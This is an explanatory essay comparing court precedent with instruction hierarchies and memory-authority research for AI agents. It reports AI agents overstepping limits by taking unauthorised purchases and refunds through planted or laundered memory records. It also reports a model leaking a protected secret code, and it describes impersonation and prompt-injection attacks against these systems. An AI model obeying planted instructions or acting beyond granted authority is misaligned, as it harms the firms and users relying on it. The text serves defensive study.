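The procedure was significantly more accurate than the guidelines in four of the five groups, by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points for people and 20.8 to 32.9 for the model. In the fifth, AmItheAsshole, a Reddit community that judges personal conflicts, the gains of 3.3 and 10.6 points weren't significant. Chen and Zhang suspect that its moderators' leniency towards ambiguous comments made precedents less useful.

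Chen and Zhang also tested whether the precedents needed to be binding. After selecting precedents, the human participants made a final decision that didn't have to match them. In the four groups where the procedure had helped, these free decisions were not significantly better than decisions based on guidelines. In AmItheAsshole, where the procedure had not helped, the free decisions beat the guidelines by 20.0 points. Chen and Zhang didn't run this comparison on the model because they couldn't fit all the precedents into one prompt. The human samples were also small, with three batches of ten comments from AmItheAsshole, two from the gaming community and one from the coronavirus community.

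Past cases helped in Chen and Zhang's work, but in the audit even correctly decided ones made Opus and Sol less accurate. The difference in tasks probably explains much of this. Chen and Zhang wanted to reproduce a community's habits, which its past decisions show better than its published rules do. In the audit, written rules determined the correct decision, and the retrieved cases were near-copies of the new case that often called for the opposite decision. The audit also had no separate step for rejecting retrieved cases that didn't apply, so the model received all of them.

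That step is the most useful part of the procedure for an agent, but Chen and Zhang's version is much looser than a court's test. In the prompt for the moderation task, a past decision counts as relevant if the new comment has "some similarities" to the old one. The prompt doesn't require the model to identify the reason behind the old decision, or to look for a difference that might make that decision inapplicable. The vote then counts every selected case equally, so three copies of one mistake would outvote two careful decisions.

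The procedure also cannot conclude that no past case applies. If the person or model rejects all 15 cases, Chen and Zhang treat this as a tie, and the most similar case decides the outcome. In the closed pool example, an agent could correctly find that none of its past decisions covers the request and still refuse the guest, because the unexplained denial in Record C had the closest wording.

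## Court hierarchies and instruction hierarchies compared

Chen and Zhang's procedure gives every selected case one vote, regardless of which court decided it. A judge would first check which court each decision came from. Developers have built a similar ranking for instructions into language models, called an *instruction hierarchy*. Each message has a privilege level, and when two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher level.

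### Ranking by role

The software that runs a model divides the model's context into messages and gives each one a role. The system message contains general rules, usually from the company that provides the model. The developer message comes from whoever built the application, such as the holiday-home firm, and the user message comes from the person typing. A tool message contains whatever a search engine, mailbox or database returned.

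Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the instruction hierarchy in 2024. According to *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), the original order of priority was system, then user, then tool. If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, the model should refuse. OpenAI later added the developer message between system and user.

Guo and colleagues, who also work at OpenAI, turn this order into a procedure:

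1. Start with the set of all possible responses.
2. Take the roles one at a time, from the highest down.
3. If at least one remaining response satisfies the role's instructions, keep only the responses that do.
4. If none does, ignore that role's instructions and go on to the next role.

Let B be the set of remaining responses and C the set of responses that satisfy the next role's instructions. B becomes B ∩ C, or stays the same if B ∩ C is empty.

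Suppose the firm's developer message forbids giving out a host's phone number, and a guest asks for it. No response satisfies both, so the agent ignores the guest's request. If the guest asks only for a reply in Spanish, the agent writes in Spanish.

Read literally, the procedure has a flaw. It treats a role's instructions as a single set, so if a guest makes a harmless request for Spanish and a forbidden request at once, the agent would ignore both. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) applies its rule to each instruction separately. An instruction is active unless it conflicts with one from a higher level, so the request for Spanish stays active. The paper's order is system, user, history (earlier turns of the conversation) and tool.

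The two definitions also differ on requests that nobody has forbidden. Suppose a retrieved email asks the agent to copy a booking to an outside address, and no higher-ranking message rules this out. Guo and colleagues' procedure keeps the instruction, because some response satisfies everyone. Kariyappa and Suh count it as a conflict if the action goes beyond what higher-ranking principals have authorised.

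They also show that the same text can be an instruction in one task and plain data in another. In their example, the system message forbids sharing project details with outsiders, and an outsider's email asks when the next model will come out. If the user wants a summary of new emails, the agent only has to report the question. If the user wants the agent to answer them, the question becomes a request for action that conflicts with the system message. A program therefore can't label records as instructions or data when it stores them and expect the labels to hold for every later task.

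### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. The first version, from 2024, ranked the platform above the developer, the developer above the user, and the user above tools. It also contained a stricter rule, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. Under this rule, quoted text, attachments and tool outputs count by default as untrusted data, and the model must treat any instructions inside them as information.

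A low-ranking instruction still has authority, so an agent follows it unless a higher-ranking one conflicts with it. An instruction that counts only as information has no authority, and the agent never follows it merely because it was given. If such an instruction is to copy a booking to an outside address, the agent can learn from it that somebody wants this done, but the principals decide whether it should happen.

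The version that OpenAI (2025) published in October 2025 also gave no authority by default to tool messages, quoted text or the model's own earlier messages. According to OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, each instruction and each policy in the Spec has an authority level. The five levels are root, system, developer, user and guideline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, explains that root-level instructions can come only from the Spec. A user can explicitly override a user-level principle, while a guideline is a weak default that can be overridden implicitly.

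OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, stresses that models must use good judgment where their instructions don't address a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection covers how conversations and memories should inform a model's view of what people want.

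The German trade site KIberblick describes that subsection in more detail. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), its rules include the following:

- A model shouldn't use a memory merely because it has one. It should weigh the benefit against the risk that the memory is out of date or that the model has misread it.
- A request made in one situation doesn't become a lasting preference unless the user says so.
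- The model should keep what the user said apart from what it inferred. A preference it inferred never overrides an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank.
- When something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask. An agent that pays bills automatically should check before paying one with new bank details.

In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the revised Spec also lets the model help people reflect but forbids it from treating its prediction of what they would decide as a decision they have made. The refund agent might be inclined to take this shortcut.

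The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude names Anthropic, operators and users as the three kinds of principal. Claude should generally trust them in that order, but the order isn't strict, since operators can't remove certain protections that users have. Claude should treat instructions inside documents, search results and tool outputs as information. If another AI agent relays an approval it has no power to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that somebody approved. How much Claude should trust stored notes depends on who can write to the channel and whether Claude can inspect it. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character with the Spec's rules of action, though the two companies have similar rules on tool outputs.

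All of this describes intended behaviour. OpenAI has acknowledged, in a statement quoted by KIberblick, that production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a test suite that OpenAI uses to measure how well models follow the Spec.

### Training a model to keep the order

Training a model to follow a hierarchy is hard because the model can score well without learning the hierarchy. If every training example that mentions a password calls for a refusal, a model can succeed by refusing whenever the word appears. Guo and colleagues designed their training set, IH-Challenge, to prevent such shortcuts.

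Each task has a simple high-priority instruction, such as "include the word 'kiwi'", and a short program that checks the answer. A second model, the attacker, writes the lower-priority message. It tries a message on the model in training, sees whether it worked, and revises it. As that model improves, the attacker has to find better attacks. Some tasks penalize needless refusal, for example by stating that a password isn't confidential and then asking for it.

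Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini this way with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Across 16 benchmarks, the average share of prompts on which the model followed the higher instruction despite a conflicting lower one rose from 84.1% to 94.1%.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| People adapting their attacks to the model | 63.8% | 88.2% |
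| System against user | 84% | 95% |
| Developer against user | 83% | 95% |
| System against developer | 86% | 86% |
| Unsafe responses, with a safety policy in the system message | 6.6% | 0.7% |

The training had small drawbacks. The model's chat answers beat those of o1, an older OpenAI model, 66% of the time, down from 71%, and a score for how well users liked the style fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Scores on science and mathematics questions barely changed.

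One attack in the study, called impersonation, is relevant to stored records. It puts a fake system message inside a low-ranking message to give the attacker authority. The trained model resisted this much better, as it should, but a model that has learned to disregard official-sounding text in low-ranking messages may also disregard a genuine instruction that arrives the same way.

### Twelve levels instead of four

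Four or five roles are too few for many organisations. A group chat may have administrators, moderators and ordinary members, all of whom write user messages. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching privilege to each instruction instead of to the message. A tag around the instruction gives its level, and a sentence at the top of the prompt explains which level takes priority. The software assigns levels according to each instruction's source, under rules a developer sets.

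To test this, Zhang and colleagues wrote 853 tasks with instruction hierarchies of up to 12 levels. They assigned the levels at random, so a model couldn't guess which instruction wins from what usually takes priority. The 427 coding tasks each contain 12 style instructions, such as two-space or four-space indentation, with an average of 9.8 conflicts per task. The model must write working code that follows the winning instruction in every conflict. The other 426 tasks add conflicting instructions to prompts from 46 real agents.

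The best models passed fewer than half of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed about 40%. These low pass rates don't mean that models ignore the levels most of the time, because one mistake fails the whole task. The coding tasks have six winning style instructions on average, so a model that got each one right 86% of the time, independently, would pass about 40% (0.86⁶ ≈ 0.40) even if all its code worked.

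When Zhang and colleagues added levels to the hierarchy while holding the difficulty of the winning instructions fixed, accuracy fell. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy dropped by more than 8% when only the format of the tags changed, whereas a court's rank doesn't depend on how its judgment is formatted. Models also responded to the particular numbers used, although 82 against 61 should mean the same as 90 against 10. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

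The prompts contained no attacks and the benchmark assumed every tag was correct, so it tests whether a model can use reliable tags, not whether it would detect forged ones. A model must first follow the usual order of roles, and the tags then settle conflicts within a role. A retrieved instruction that arrived in a tool message would still rank below the user's instructions, even with the highest possible tag.

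### Where models go wrong

To find out why models break the hierarchy, Kariyappa and Suh divided obedience into three stages. A model must identify the relevant instructions, resolve the conflict between them, and then write a response that follows the resolution. They gave models tasks containing two instructions known to conflict, with zero, four or eight ordinary exchanges between them. They then used a model to examine the written reasoning and find the first stage that failed. They treat that reasoning as fallible evidence of what happened inside the model.

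Models generally handled conflicting instructions worse in longer conversations, though for different reasons. On format tasks, when no exchanges separated the conflicting instructions, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly failed by resolving the conflict wrongly. After eight exchanges, it more often failed to identify the system's instruction at all. On safety tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures mostly came at the last stage, when it wrote the answer. In one example of this kind of failure, a model's system message contained a secret code and forbade revealing it. When the user asked for the system's instructions as pseudocode, the model noted the ban in its reasoning but included the code in its answer.

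A simpler test suggests that models can often find the rules they fail to follow. The system message told Gemma-4-31B-IT to answer only in English, and the last user message asked for the previous answer in French. The model kept to English in 61.7% of cases when there was one exchange between the two messages, and in none when there were eight. Yet when Kariyappa and Suh asked the same model directly whether the request conflicted with a higher instruction, it was almost always right. For an agent with a memory, retrieving the correct rule and putting it in the context may not be enough to make it follow the rule.

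Two monitors use this ability, and neither needs training. The *input monitor* runs a second copy of the model alongside the first to look for a conflict, and restarts the answer with a warning if it finds one. The *output monitor* reads the draft and has the model rewrite it if it breaks a higher-priority instruction. On format tasks, the output monitor cut violations by 81% to 99% across three models. It increased the typical response time by 48%, compared with 17% for the input monitor.

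The gains were smaller against attackers who adapted. For GPT-5.3, the input monitor reduced successful attacks by 45% and the output monitor by 30%. The input monitor had flagged almost all of the attacks that still succeeded, so the model followed the wrong instruction despite a warning about the conflict. A general reminder about the hierarchy did worse, and under adaptive attack it made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more likely to fail. General instructions also had a limited effect in the audit by Yao and colleagues, where they weakened the influence of past outcomes on DeepSeek but did not remove it.

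### How courts do it differently

A court's ruling keeps its rank wherever it is quoted. If a lawyer quotes a Supreme Court decision in a brief, the judge can look it up, and if the quotation is accurate and the decision still stands, it binds her just as if she had found it herself. In most instruction hierarchies, by contrast, a text's rank depends on the channel it arrives through. The same sentence by the same person has the developer's rank in the developer message and the tool's rank in a search result.

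An instruction's message slot is a sensible stand-in for its author, because the software controls the slot. A user can type "this is the firm speaking" but can't put those words into the developer message. Courts can rank statements by author because judges can check a quotation against a published record, but an agent searching a store of unsigned sentences has no such record.

Courts also have jurisdiction, so two courts of equal rank can bind different judges. In an instruction hierarchy, one of any two levels is higher, whatever the subject. Suppose the firm has a finance manager who decides refunds and a safety officer who decides whether a home is fit to use. The manager should prevail on refunds and the officer on gas leaks. A single ranking can't allow this, however many levels it has, because the manager would have to be both above and below the officer. The firm needs a separate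 ranking for each subject.

A lower court must either follow a binding precedent or distinguish it. The benchmarks rarely test anything like distinguishing, because their builders choose the two conflicting instructions in advance and the higher one always covers the case. The IH-Challenge tasks that penalize needless refusal come closest, since the model has to notice that a rule about secrets doesn't apply to a password that isn't secret. The Model Spec requires more than the benchmarks measure, and Mowshowitz welcomes its extended discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of an instruction.

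A lower-ranked instruction that loses a conflict has no further effect on the response, whereas a judge may still give weight to a foreign ruling that she is free to reject. The Spec's guideline level is a little like persuasive authority, but a guideline applies unless something displaces it, while a foreign ruling has no effect unless a judge chooses to rely on it.

Court hierarchies and instruction hierarchies also differ in how ties are settled. Most appeal courts must follow their own earlier decisions, so the older ruling prevails. Under the rule Zhang and colleagues put in their prompts, when two instructions have the same level, the one that appears later in the prompt prevails. This usually makes sense for instructions, because people change their minds and their latest word should count. But an agent's search results normally appear after the developer's message, so a retrieved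 instruction from last spring can appear after one the developer wrote this morning and look newer.

An instruction hierarchy ranks instructions, but many records only make factual claims. Suppose a guest tells an agent that the pool closed on Monday, but the maintenance log, which the agent reads through a tool, lists Wednesday. The guest, as the user, outranks the tool, but this doesn't make the guest more likely to be right about the date. Kariyappa and Suh separate the part of a message that asks for something from the part that only supplies content, and they apply their rule for resolving conflicts only to the requests. How far to believe the content is a question of evidence. An agent that also applied the ranking to facts would believe the guest over the log, even though the guest has money at stake and the people who keep the log don't.

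### An old instruction comes back

These differences matter most when a tool returns a principal's own words. In May, the holiday-home firm wrote in its developer message, "Never give a guest the host's phone number," and the agent saved the sentence to its store. In July, the firm rewrote the developer message, and the new version doesn't mention phone numbers. In October, a guest who is locked out at night asks for the host's number. The agent searches its store and gets the May sentence back in a tool message.

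In an instruction hierarchy, the developer ranks above the user, and the user ranks above the tool. A retrieved sentence that conflicts with the user's request therefore overrides it if the sentence has the developer's rank, but not if it has the tool's.

There is a good case for giving the sentence the firm's rank. The firm had the power to make the rule, and saving the sentence in a file doesn't change who wrote it. A judge wouldn't demote a Supreme Court ruling because a clerk fetched it from an archive. Ranking the sentence as tool output would also defeat much of the purpose of a memory. Any guest's request would override the firm's standing instructions once those instructions left the developer message, even if the software had moved them only to save space.

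The argument for giving the record the tool's rank is that the agent sees only a sentence in a search result, which anyone able to write to the store could have put there. If such sentences received the firm's rank, an outsider could give orders as the firm by planting a single record. This would be the impersonation attack from IH-Challenge, except that the outsider would plant the record five months before the agent reads it.

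Even a genuine instruction may no longer be in force. *Chevron* bound lower courts until the Supreme Court overruled it, however long the justices went without relying on it. If the firm had only stayed silent since July, the May rule should likewise still apply. But the firm replaced the whole message, which is more like a legislature replacing an old code with a new one. The new message may omit the rule because the hosts had agreed to share their numbers, or because somebody forgot to copy a line.

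Forgotten rules of this kind do damage. In *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot* (2026), Sam Illingworth describes telling a research tool to collect only peer-reviewed work. The field then moved towards preprints and papers from AI laboratories, but for months one line in a memory file kept that material out. No error message appeared, and the only sign of the problem was the missing papers. Illingworth had the authority to give the instruction and had given it, so checking its author would not have caught the problem.

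| The May sentence is... | Ranked as the firm's instruction | Ranked as tool output |
|---|---|---|
| genuine and still in force | The agent correctly withholds the number | The agent reveals a number the firm protects |
| genuine but withdrawn in July | The agent withholds the number for no reason | The agent correctly gives the number |
| forged | The agent obeys the forger | The agent correctly ignores the forger |

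The tool's rank gives the right result in two of the three rows, but that count isn't very informative because the first row may be by far the most common in an ordinary week. The consequences of a mistake also differ, since the agent can still give out a number after a ten-minute delay but can't take it back once it has.

The consequences change if the old sentence *grants* a power. Suppose it reads, "You may now approve refunds of up to 1,000 euros," while the current developer message still requires a manager's approval above 300. If the agent gives the sentence the tool's rank, the developer message prevails and a guest waits for a manager. If the agent gives it the firm's rank, the two instructions tie, and the rule that the later text prevails would let the agent pay out 1,000 euros because of a search result. An agent therefore has more reason to be suspicious of an old permission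 than of an old restriction, although Illingworth's filter was a restriction and did harm for months.

Both rankings make the mistake of using one number for two questions: whether an instruction is real and still in force, and what rank it has. A judge who doubts a citation checks whether the case exists and is still good law, and if it is, she gives it full weight. The agent can likewise treat the May sentence as a report that the firm once issued an instruction. How far to believe the report depends on who can write to the store and whether the store would show a withdrawal. If the report is true and the instruction is still in force, the instruction has the firm's rank. Anthropic's rule on relayed approvals follows the same pattern, and so does the Spec's advice to check before paying a bill with new bank details.

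Until the agent can find out, it can look for a response that is acceptable either way. Mowshowitz reports that the revised Spec recommends this for ambiguous requests. The guest needs the phone number only to get through the door, so the agent could ring the host itself, or pass the guest to the firm's night line, without revealing anything. Asking the firm would then settle whether the May rule still stands, provided the agent stores the answer with a note of who gave it and when.

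## How records gain or lose authority when they are written to memory

If the firm answers the agent's question about the host's phone number, a program has to record the answer. The wording of that record determines whether a later agent can tell the firm's order from something a guest once said. American courts face a similar problem when they publish decisions, and they have two practices for marking text that looks like binding law but isn't.

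### The syllabus and the non-precedential opinion

The U.S. Supreme Court releases most of its opinions with a *syllabus*, a summary printed before the opinion. A note at the top states that the syllabus "constitutes no part of the opinion of the Court" and that the Reporter of Decisions, a Court official, prepared it for the reader's convenience. The note cites *United States v. Detroit Timber & Lumber Co.* (1906), a property dispute. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Explaining the First Citation in Every Supreme Court Slip Opinion* recounts how a lawyer in that case relied on an earlier decision, *Hawley v. Diller*, but described it using the reporter's summary, which suited his client better than the opinion did. The Court answered that the summary gave only the reporter's understanding of the decision, and that the reporter had misinterpreted its scope.

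A summary can still have authority if the right people adopt it. The 1906 opinion acknowledged that some states had a different rule. Ohio's supreme court said in 1979 that the state's law had been in the syllabus, the summary of an opinion, since 1858, and that anything else in an opinion was the writer's personal view. Ohio's judges approved the syllabus as their own statement of the law, whereas the federal justices leave the reporter to write theirs.

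The second practice applies to whole opinions. Federal courts of appeals decide more cases than they can write careful opinions for, so they mark most of their opinions as non-precedential. These opinions explain the result to the parties but, under the courts' rules, don't bind later panels.

Judge Richard Arnold of the Eighth Circuit made the best-known objection to the rule that unpublished opinions don't bind later courts, in *Anastasoff v. United States* (2000). Faye Anastasoff's claim for a tax refund had arrived one day after a three-year limit, and she argued that the date of posting should count. The same court had rejected that argument in an unpublished opinion of 1992, but she said that opinion wasn't binding. Arnold held that it was, and that the court's rule denying it binding force was unconstitutional. The Constitution gives federal courts only judicial power. In his view,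 a judge who decides a case also declares a rule that must govern the next similar case, so a court exceeds its judicial power if it chooses which of its decisions will count.

In December 2000 the full Eighth Circuit vacated Arnold's ruling because the government had paid the refund, leaving nothing to dispute. In *Hart v. Massanari* (2001), Judge Kozinski of the Ninth Circuit rejected Arnold's reading of the Constitution. He also argued that a precedent needs careful wording because it will govern people outside the case, while an opinion written for parties who already know the facts can leave those facts out. Under a later national rule, federal appeals courts may not forbid lawyers to cite unpublished opinions issued since the start of 2007, but each court still decides how much weight to give them.

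A firm could mark its agent's decisions as non-precedential in the same way. Arnold's constitutional argument wouldn't apply, but his concern about unequal treatment still would. If one guest gets a refund on Monday and the agent refuses another on the same facts on Tuesday, the second guest could fairly complain. Kozinski's reply fits Record C, the agent's unexplained denial, which wouldn't help anyone decide a later case.

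A lawyer who reads a syllabus sees the warning on the same page and can turn to the opinion, but an agent that retrieves Record E, the summary reading "Policy: refunds capped at 10%", has neither a warning nor the original.

### Authority collapse

During consolidation, a program turns a conversation into short, lasting records. It can keep a claim but drop the information about its source that limited what an agent could do with the claim. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this loss *authority collapse*.

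In one example, a customer asks an airline's AI agent about cancellations. In the first version, the customer adds that their home city is Asterhaven. In the second, the customer never mentions a city, but a tool returns text that includes the line "A third-party report says the user's home city is Asterhaven." Both versions can end up in memory as "The user's home city is Asterhaven," but the agent should put that city on a form for the customer only if the customer stated it.

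The definition compares two sets. Let Π(ℓ) be the uses that a source with label ℓ permits, and let Π̂(m) be the uses that the stored record m appears to allow. Consolidation has upgraded the record's authority if

Π̂(m) ⊄ Π(ℓ),

which means that the record appears to allow at least one use its source doesn't. The claim itself may be perfectly true. The customer may well live in Asterhaven.

Zhan and colleagues use three labels:

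- **Authorized.** The user stated or endorsed the claim, so it can support an action on the user's behalf.
- **Attested.** The record shows what a trusted source asserted, but not what the user wants.
- **Unendorsed.** The agent may keep the claim as context but needs the user's approval before acting on it.

The AuthMem-Bench benchmark labels claims from the user Authorized, claims from the assistant Attested, and claims from tools Unendorsed. This mapping is a policy that each developer can change. The holiday-home firm would have to change it, because its own booking database and a stranger's email both reach the agent through tools.

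The benchmark takes 50 customer-service conversations and adds a claim to each in seven ways, giving 350 matched pairs. An outsider's report might turn into a fact about the user, for example, or the assistant's suggestion into the user's decision. In one version of each pair the user states the claim, and in the other only the unauthorised source does. The later task is identical in both and requires a detail that the request leaves out, so the agent can get it only from memory. Using that detail is correct in the first version and forbidden in the second.

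### Why some low error rates mislead

Zhan and colleagues tested seven language models with each of seven sets of instructions for writing memories, most of them adapted from commercial or open-source memory systems. Authority collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations. Another model judged that the combinations stored, on average, 17.8% of the unauthorised claims as if they had authority.

That average looks low mainly because the writers omitted 74.0% of the unauthorised claims. They stored only 8.2% with the source's limits intact, so more than two thirds of the claims they stored lost those limits. GPT-5.5 had the lowest average upgrade rate, at 5.2%, but it stored only 11.2% of the unauthorised claims. The one combination with no upgrades omitted all 350 claims.

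Omission isn't always a fault. The instructions in that combination restricted memories to what the user and the assistant had said, and the model still kept 52.6% of users' own claims. An agent that only needs its user's preferences could work well this way. The refund agent couldn't, because a writer that ignored everyone except the firm would lose reports from the hosts and maintenance staff who know when a pool closed.

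To separate forgetting from mislabelling, Zhan and colleagues marked the claim in each conversation and told the writer to store it. In another test, they also told the writer to record who said what and whether the user had endorsed it.

| Instructions to the writer | Unauthorised claims stored | Unauthorised claims upgraded | Authorised claims stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store whatever will be useful | 25.3% | 21.6% | 58.0% |
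| Also store the marked claim | 83.5% | 55.8% | 98.2% |
| Also preserve its source | 82.5% | 9.9% | 98.6% |

Better recall led the memory writers to make more authority errors until their instructions mentioned sources. A developer who improves a memory system's recall scores could therefore increase its authority errors without noticing. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the main weakness lies in the underlying models. Upgrade rates under the source-aware instructions did differ a lot between models, at 2.3% for GPT-5.5 and 29.7% for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. But one paragraph of instructions removed more than four fifths of the upgrades, so poor instructions seem to be a major cause too.

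Ordinary instructions also affected how often claims were upgraded. GPT-5.5 stored 25 unauthorised claims and upgraded 23 of them when it was told to write short declarative sentences without provenance. When told to qualify anything uncertain or reported, it stored 44 but upgraded only 13.

### What the agent does with an unlabelled record

A badly written record does harm only when an agent acts on it, so Zhan and colleagues gave seven models a ready-made record and the later task. They then counted how often each took the exact action in question.

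| What the model saw | Acted when it had no authority | Acted when it had authority |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim and its source, in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim and a warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim, always labelled Unendorsed | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| The claim and its correct label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim, its source in words and its correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

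The two figures in the first row had to be almost equal because the models saw the same text in both versions. In that row, models acted on a bare claim about half the time, even though they could have asked the user. The general warning and the blanket label made them act less often in both versions but didn't help them tell the two apart.

Correct labels helped. Surprisingly, stating the source in words, as in "a third-party report says", helped far less. But only the labels came with an explanation of what each one permitted, which may account for some of their advantage. Developers who add labels should therefore include that explanation too.

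The final test ran the whole process from conversation to action. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the memories and later acted on them. In between, Qwen3.7-Max read the conversation and picked the message that best supported each memory. Ordinary code then turned that message's role into a label, so Qwen didn't have to judge authority itself. The resulting labels matched the reference labels for 98.7% of 4,453 memories.

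The agent took the forbidden action in 59 of 350 cases (16.9%) without labels and in none with them. It completed 140 of the 350 authorised tasks with labels, compared with 139 without them. Success stayed at 40% partly because the writer had failed to store 94 of the authorised claims, which labels could not restore.

The count of zero forbidden actions is uncertain, partly because Zhan and colleagues chose the two models using some of the same pairs. On the 70 pairs they had held back, forbidden actions fell from 10 to none, but those pairs come from only ten conversations, so the true error rate could still be a few per cent. The method also needs the original conversation when the program assigns the labels, so a firm that keeps only its summaries can't add labels this way later.

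### When an agent's own log becomes a permission

AuthMem-Bench tests whether a record kept the right source. Permissions in an organisation also change, and a memory has to be updated to reflect them. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) tests whether this happens correctly when there is no attacker. In its setup, a *writer* model maintains a memory of who may do what, and an *executor* model acts on that memory without seeing the history behind it. A hidden ledger records what the organisation actually authorised.

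In one case, an approver lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a supplier for up to 6,000 dollars, then narrows the permission to lunches. Later, an accounting record happens to list the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". The writer adds refreshments to the permission in memory, and the executor places a 6,000-dollar order for them. The order is within the permission as recorded, and nobody has lied.

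Errors like this were much more common when the writer updated its memory step by step. With structured records, executors then took 27.7% of unauthorised actions on average across three business domains, compared with 0.8% when the writer read the whole history at once. The memory was the cause. When it wrongly showed an action as permitted, the executor took that action in 99.0% of trials. After Cerruti and colleagues replaced the faulty memory with a correct one, the executor took the action in 1 of 390 trials.

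Cerruti and colleagues then fed the agent's own decisions back into its memory. After each request, what the executor had done was recorded in a log line, and the writer updated the memory before the next request. A control group received the same number of updates with neutral content. Over three rounds, the writers created 171 permission records whose only cited source was the agent's own log, against 4 in the control. The models used as judges attributed nearly all the failures that entered through log lines to the writer reading an escalation, a refusal or an order as a grant of permission.

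By the third round, the share of authorised requests that executors carried out was 14.3 percentage points lower than in the control, while unauthorised actions rose by less than three points. This drop was largest in cybersecurity, where the final memories also held fewer genuine permissions, 4.4 on average against 5.8. Cerruti and colleagues haven't identified which log lines displaced the genuine permissions.

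A clerk who notes "motion denied" in a court's records doesn't create a power to deny motions, though a reader could in principle mistake the note for one. An AI agent that issues refunds likewise needs to separate records of what it did from records of what it was authorised to do. The record "Refund of 280 euros paid" is good evidence that the agent made a payment, but it gives no reason to think that anyone had authorised it. If the agent's memory store files both kinds of record under "permissions", the agent won't be able to tell them apart later.

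Cerruti and colleagues tested a filter that deleted a recorded permission unless every source it cited was entitled to grant it. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3%, but legitimate ones fell from 93.1% to 53.2%, because the filter threw out valid permissions that also cited a colleague. It also kept records that cited the right person but got the terms wrong, the same kind of error that the lawyer in *Detroit Timber* ran into.

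Telling the writer to record only permissions from an authorised approver worked well in two domains, including finance, where it cut unauthorised actions from 45.9% to 11.8% without blocking more legitimate ones. But in cybersecurity it raised unauthorised actions from 10.5% to 20.4%, because the writers produced more malformed updates, which the software rejected, leaving outdated permissions in memory.

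Rebuilding the memory from the full history every three steps did best overall, with rates of 4.3% for unauthorised actions and 96.0% for legitimate ones, but it required up to three times as much reading. Timing also mattered in a small test on purchasing, where the rate of unauthorised actions was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading message and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed it.

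### SAFE-Mem and the uses of a claim

A filter that can only keep or discard a record either allows its bad uses or loses its good ones. *SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the record and limiting its uses. The system sorts claims into five kinds, ordered by how much of the agent's conduct each kind binds. The examples here are from the holiday-home firm.

| Kind, from weakest to strongest | What it binds | Example |
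|---|---|---|
| Description | Nothing; it reports what a source said | The host wrote that refunds have a cap |
| Attribute | Answers about a person or thing | The firm's head office is in Lisbon |
| Preference | Choices made for someone | The firm prefers to move guests rather than refund them |
| Rule | Every occasion that meets its condition | Guests must report faults within 72 hours |
| Permission | What the agent may do, or whom it may trust | The agent may pay refunds of up to 300 euros |

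When a model extracts a claim, it assigns the claim a kind. The claim's *authority* is the strongest kind that its source could establish, which the software derives from the channel the words came through. A principal's own message can establish anything up to a permission. Another participant in a conversation can establish their own attributes. A web page, email or document can establish only a description, even if its text includes statements about its own importance.

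A claim c then serves at the lower of the two levels:

level(c) = min(kind(c), authority(c)).

The host's email (Record D) contains a rule-kind claim that refunds are capped at 10%. Because the claim came from an email, both its authority and its level are description. The kind of claim can also limit the level. If the firm mentions that a host likes late arrivals, the source could establish a permission, but the claim only describes the host. The agent can use it to answer a question about the host, but it isn't evidence of the firm's own preferences.

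When a request q arrives, a model that sees only the request decides what kind of claim would answer it and whom it concerns. The system admits a claim c if

level(c) ≥ use(q), and either use(q) = description or target(q) ∈ scope(c).

The *scope* is the set of parties over whom the source has authority. The agent sees the host's claim when the question is "What did the host say about refunds?", which calls for a description, but not when it is "How much may we refund this guest?", which calls for a rule that the host has no authority to set. The system applies this test before it ranks claims by similarity, so a close match in wording can't make up for missing authority. It applies the test again when the agent calls a tool.

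A claim also takes the lowest authority of any text the model was reading when it extracted the claim. Applying this rule to whole conversations would bring back the blanket Unendorsed label, since most conversations include some outside text. SAFE-Mem avoids this by extracting claims sentence by sentence. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user, Alice, writes, "Remember that we only buy EU-hosted services," and pastes in a product review to summarise. A hidden line in the review says that her team has approved the product. The system extracts her rule from her own sentence, without the review in view, and stores it with her authority. It treats the supposed approval only as a description of what the review said.

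If Alice instead asked the agent to remember the settings in a document, the system would give those claims her authority, but only as the kind of record she asked for. A request to remember a preference can't turn part of a document into a permission. Ohio's syllabus became law in roughly the same way, because somebody with the power to make law adopted it. The weakness is that a principal who carelessly agrees to save a web page's recommendation also gives it their authority.

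### What SAFE-Mem keeps and what it lets through

Li and colleagues tested the system on requests paired with outside documents, some of which were written to plant a false preference, policy or permission. They compared it with several defences. The strictest, TMA-NM, withholds every record derived from outside content. The ranges below cover four language models.

| | No defence | TMA-NM | SAFE-Mem |
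|---|---|---|---|
| Planted claims that the agent endorsed or acted on | 10.9–49.8% | 0.5–2.7% | 1.5–6.2% |
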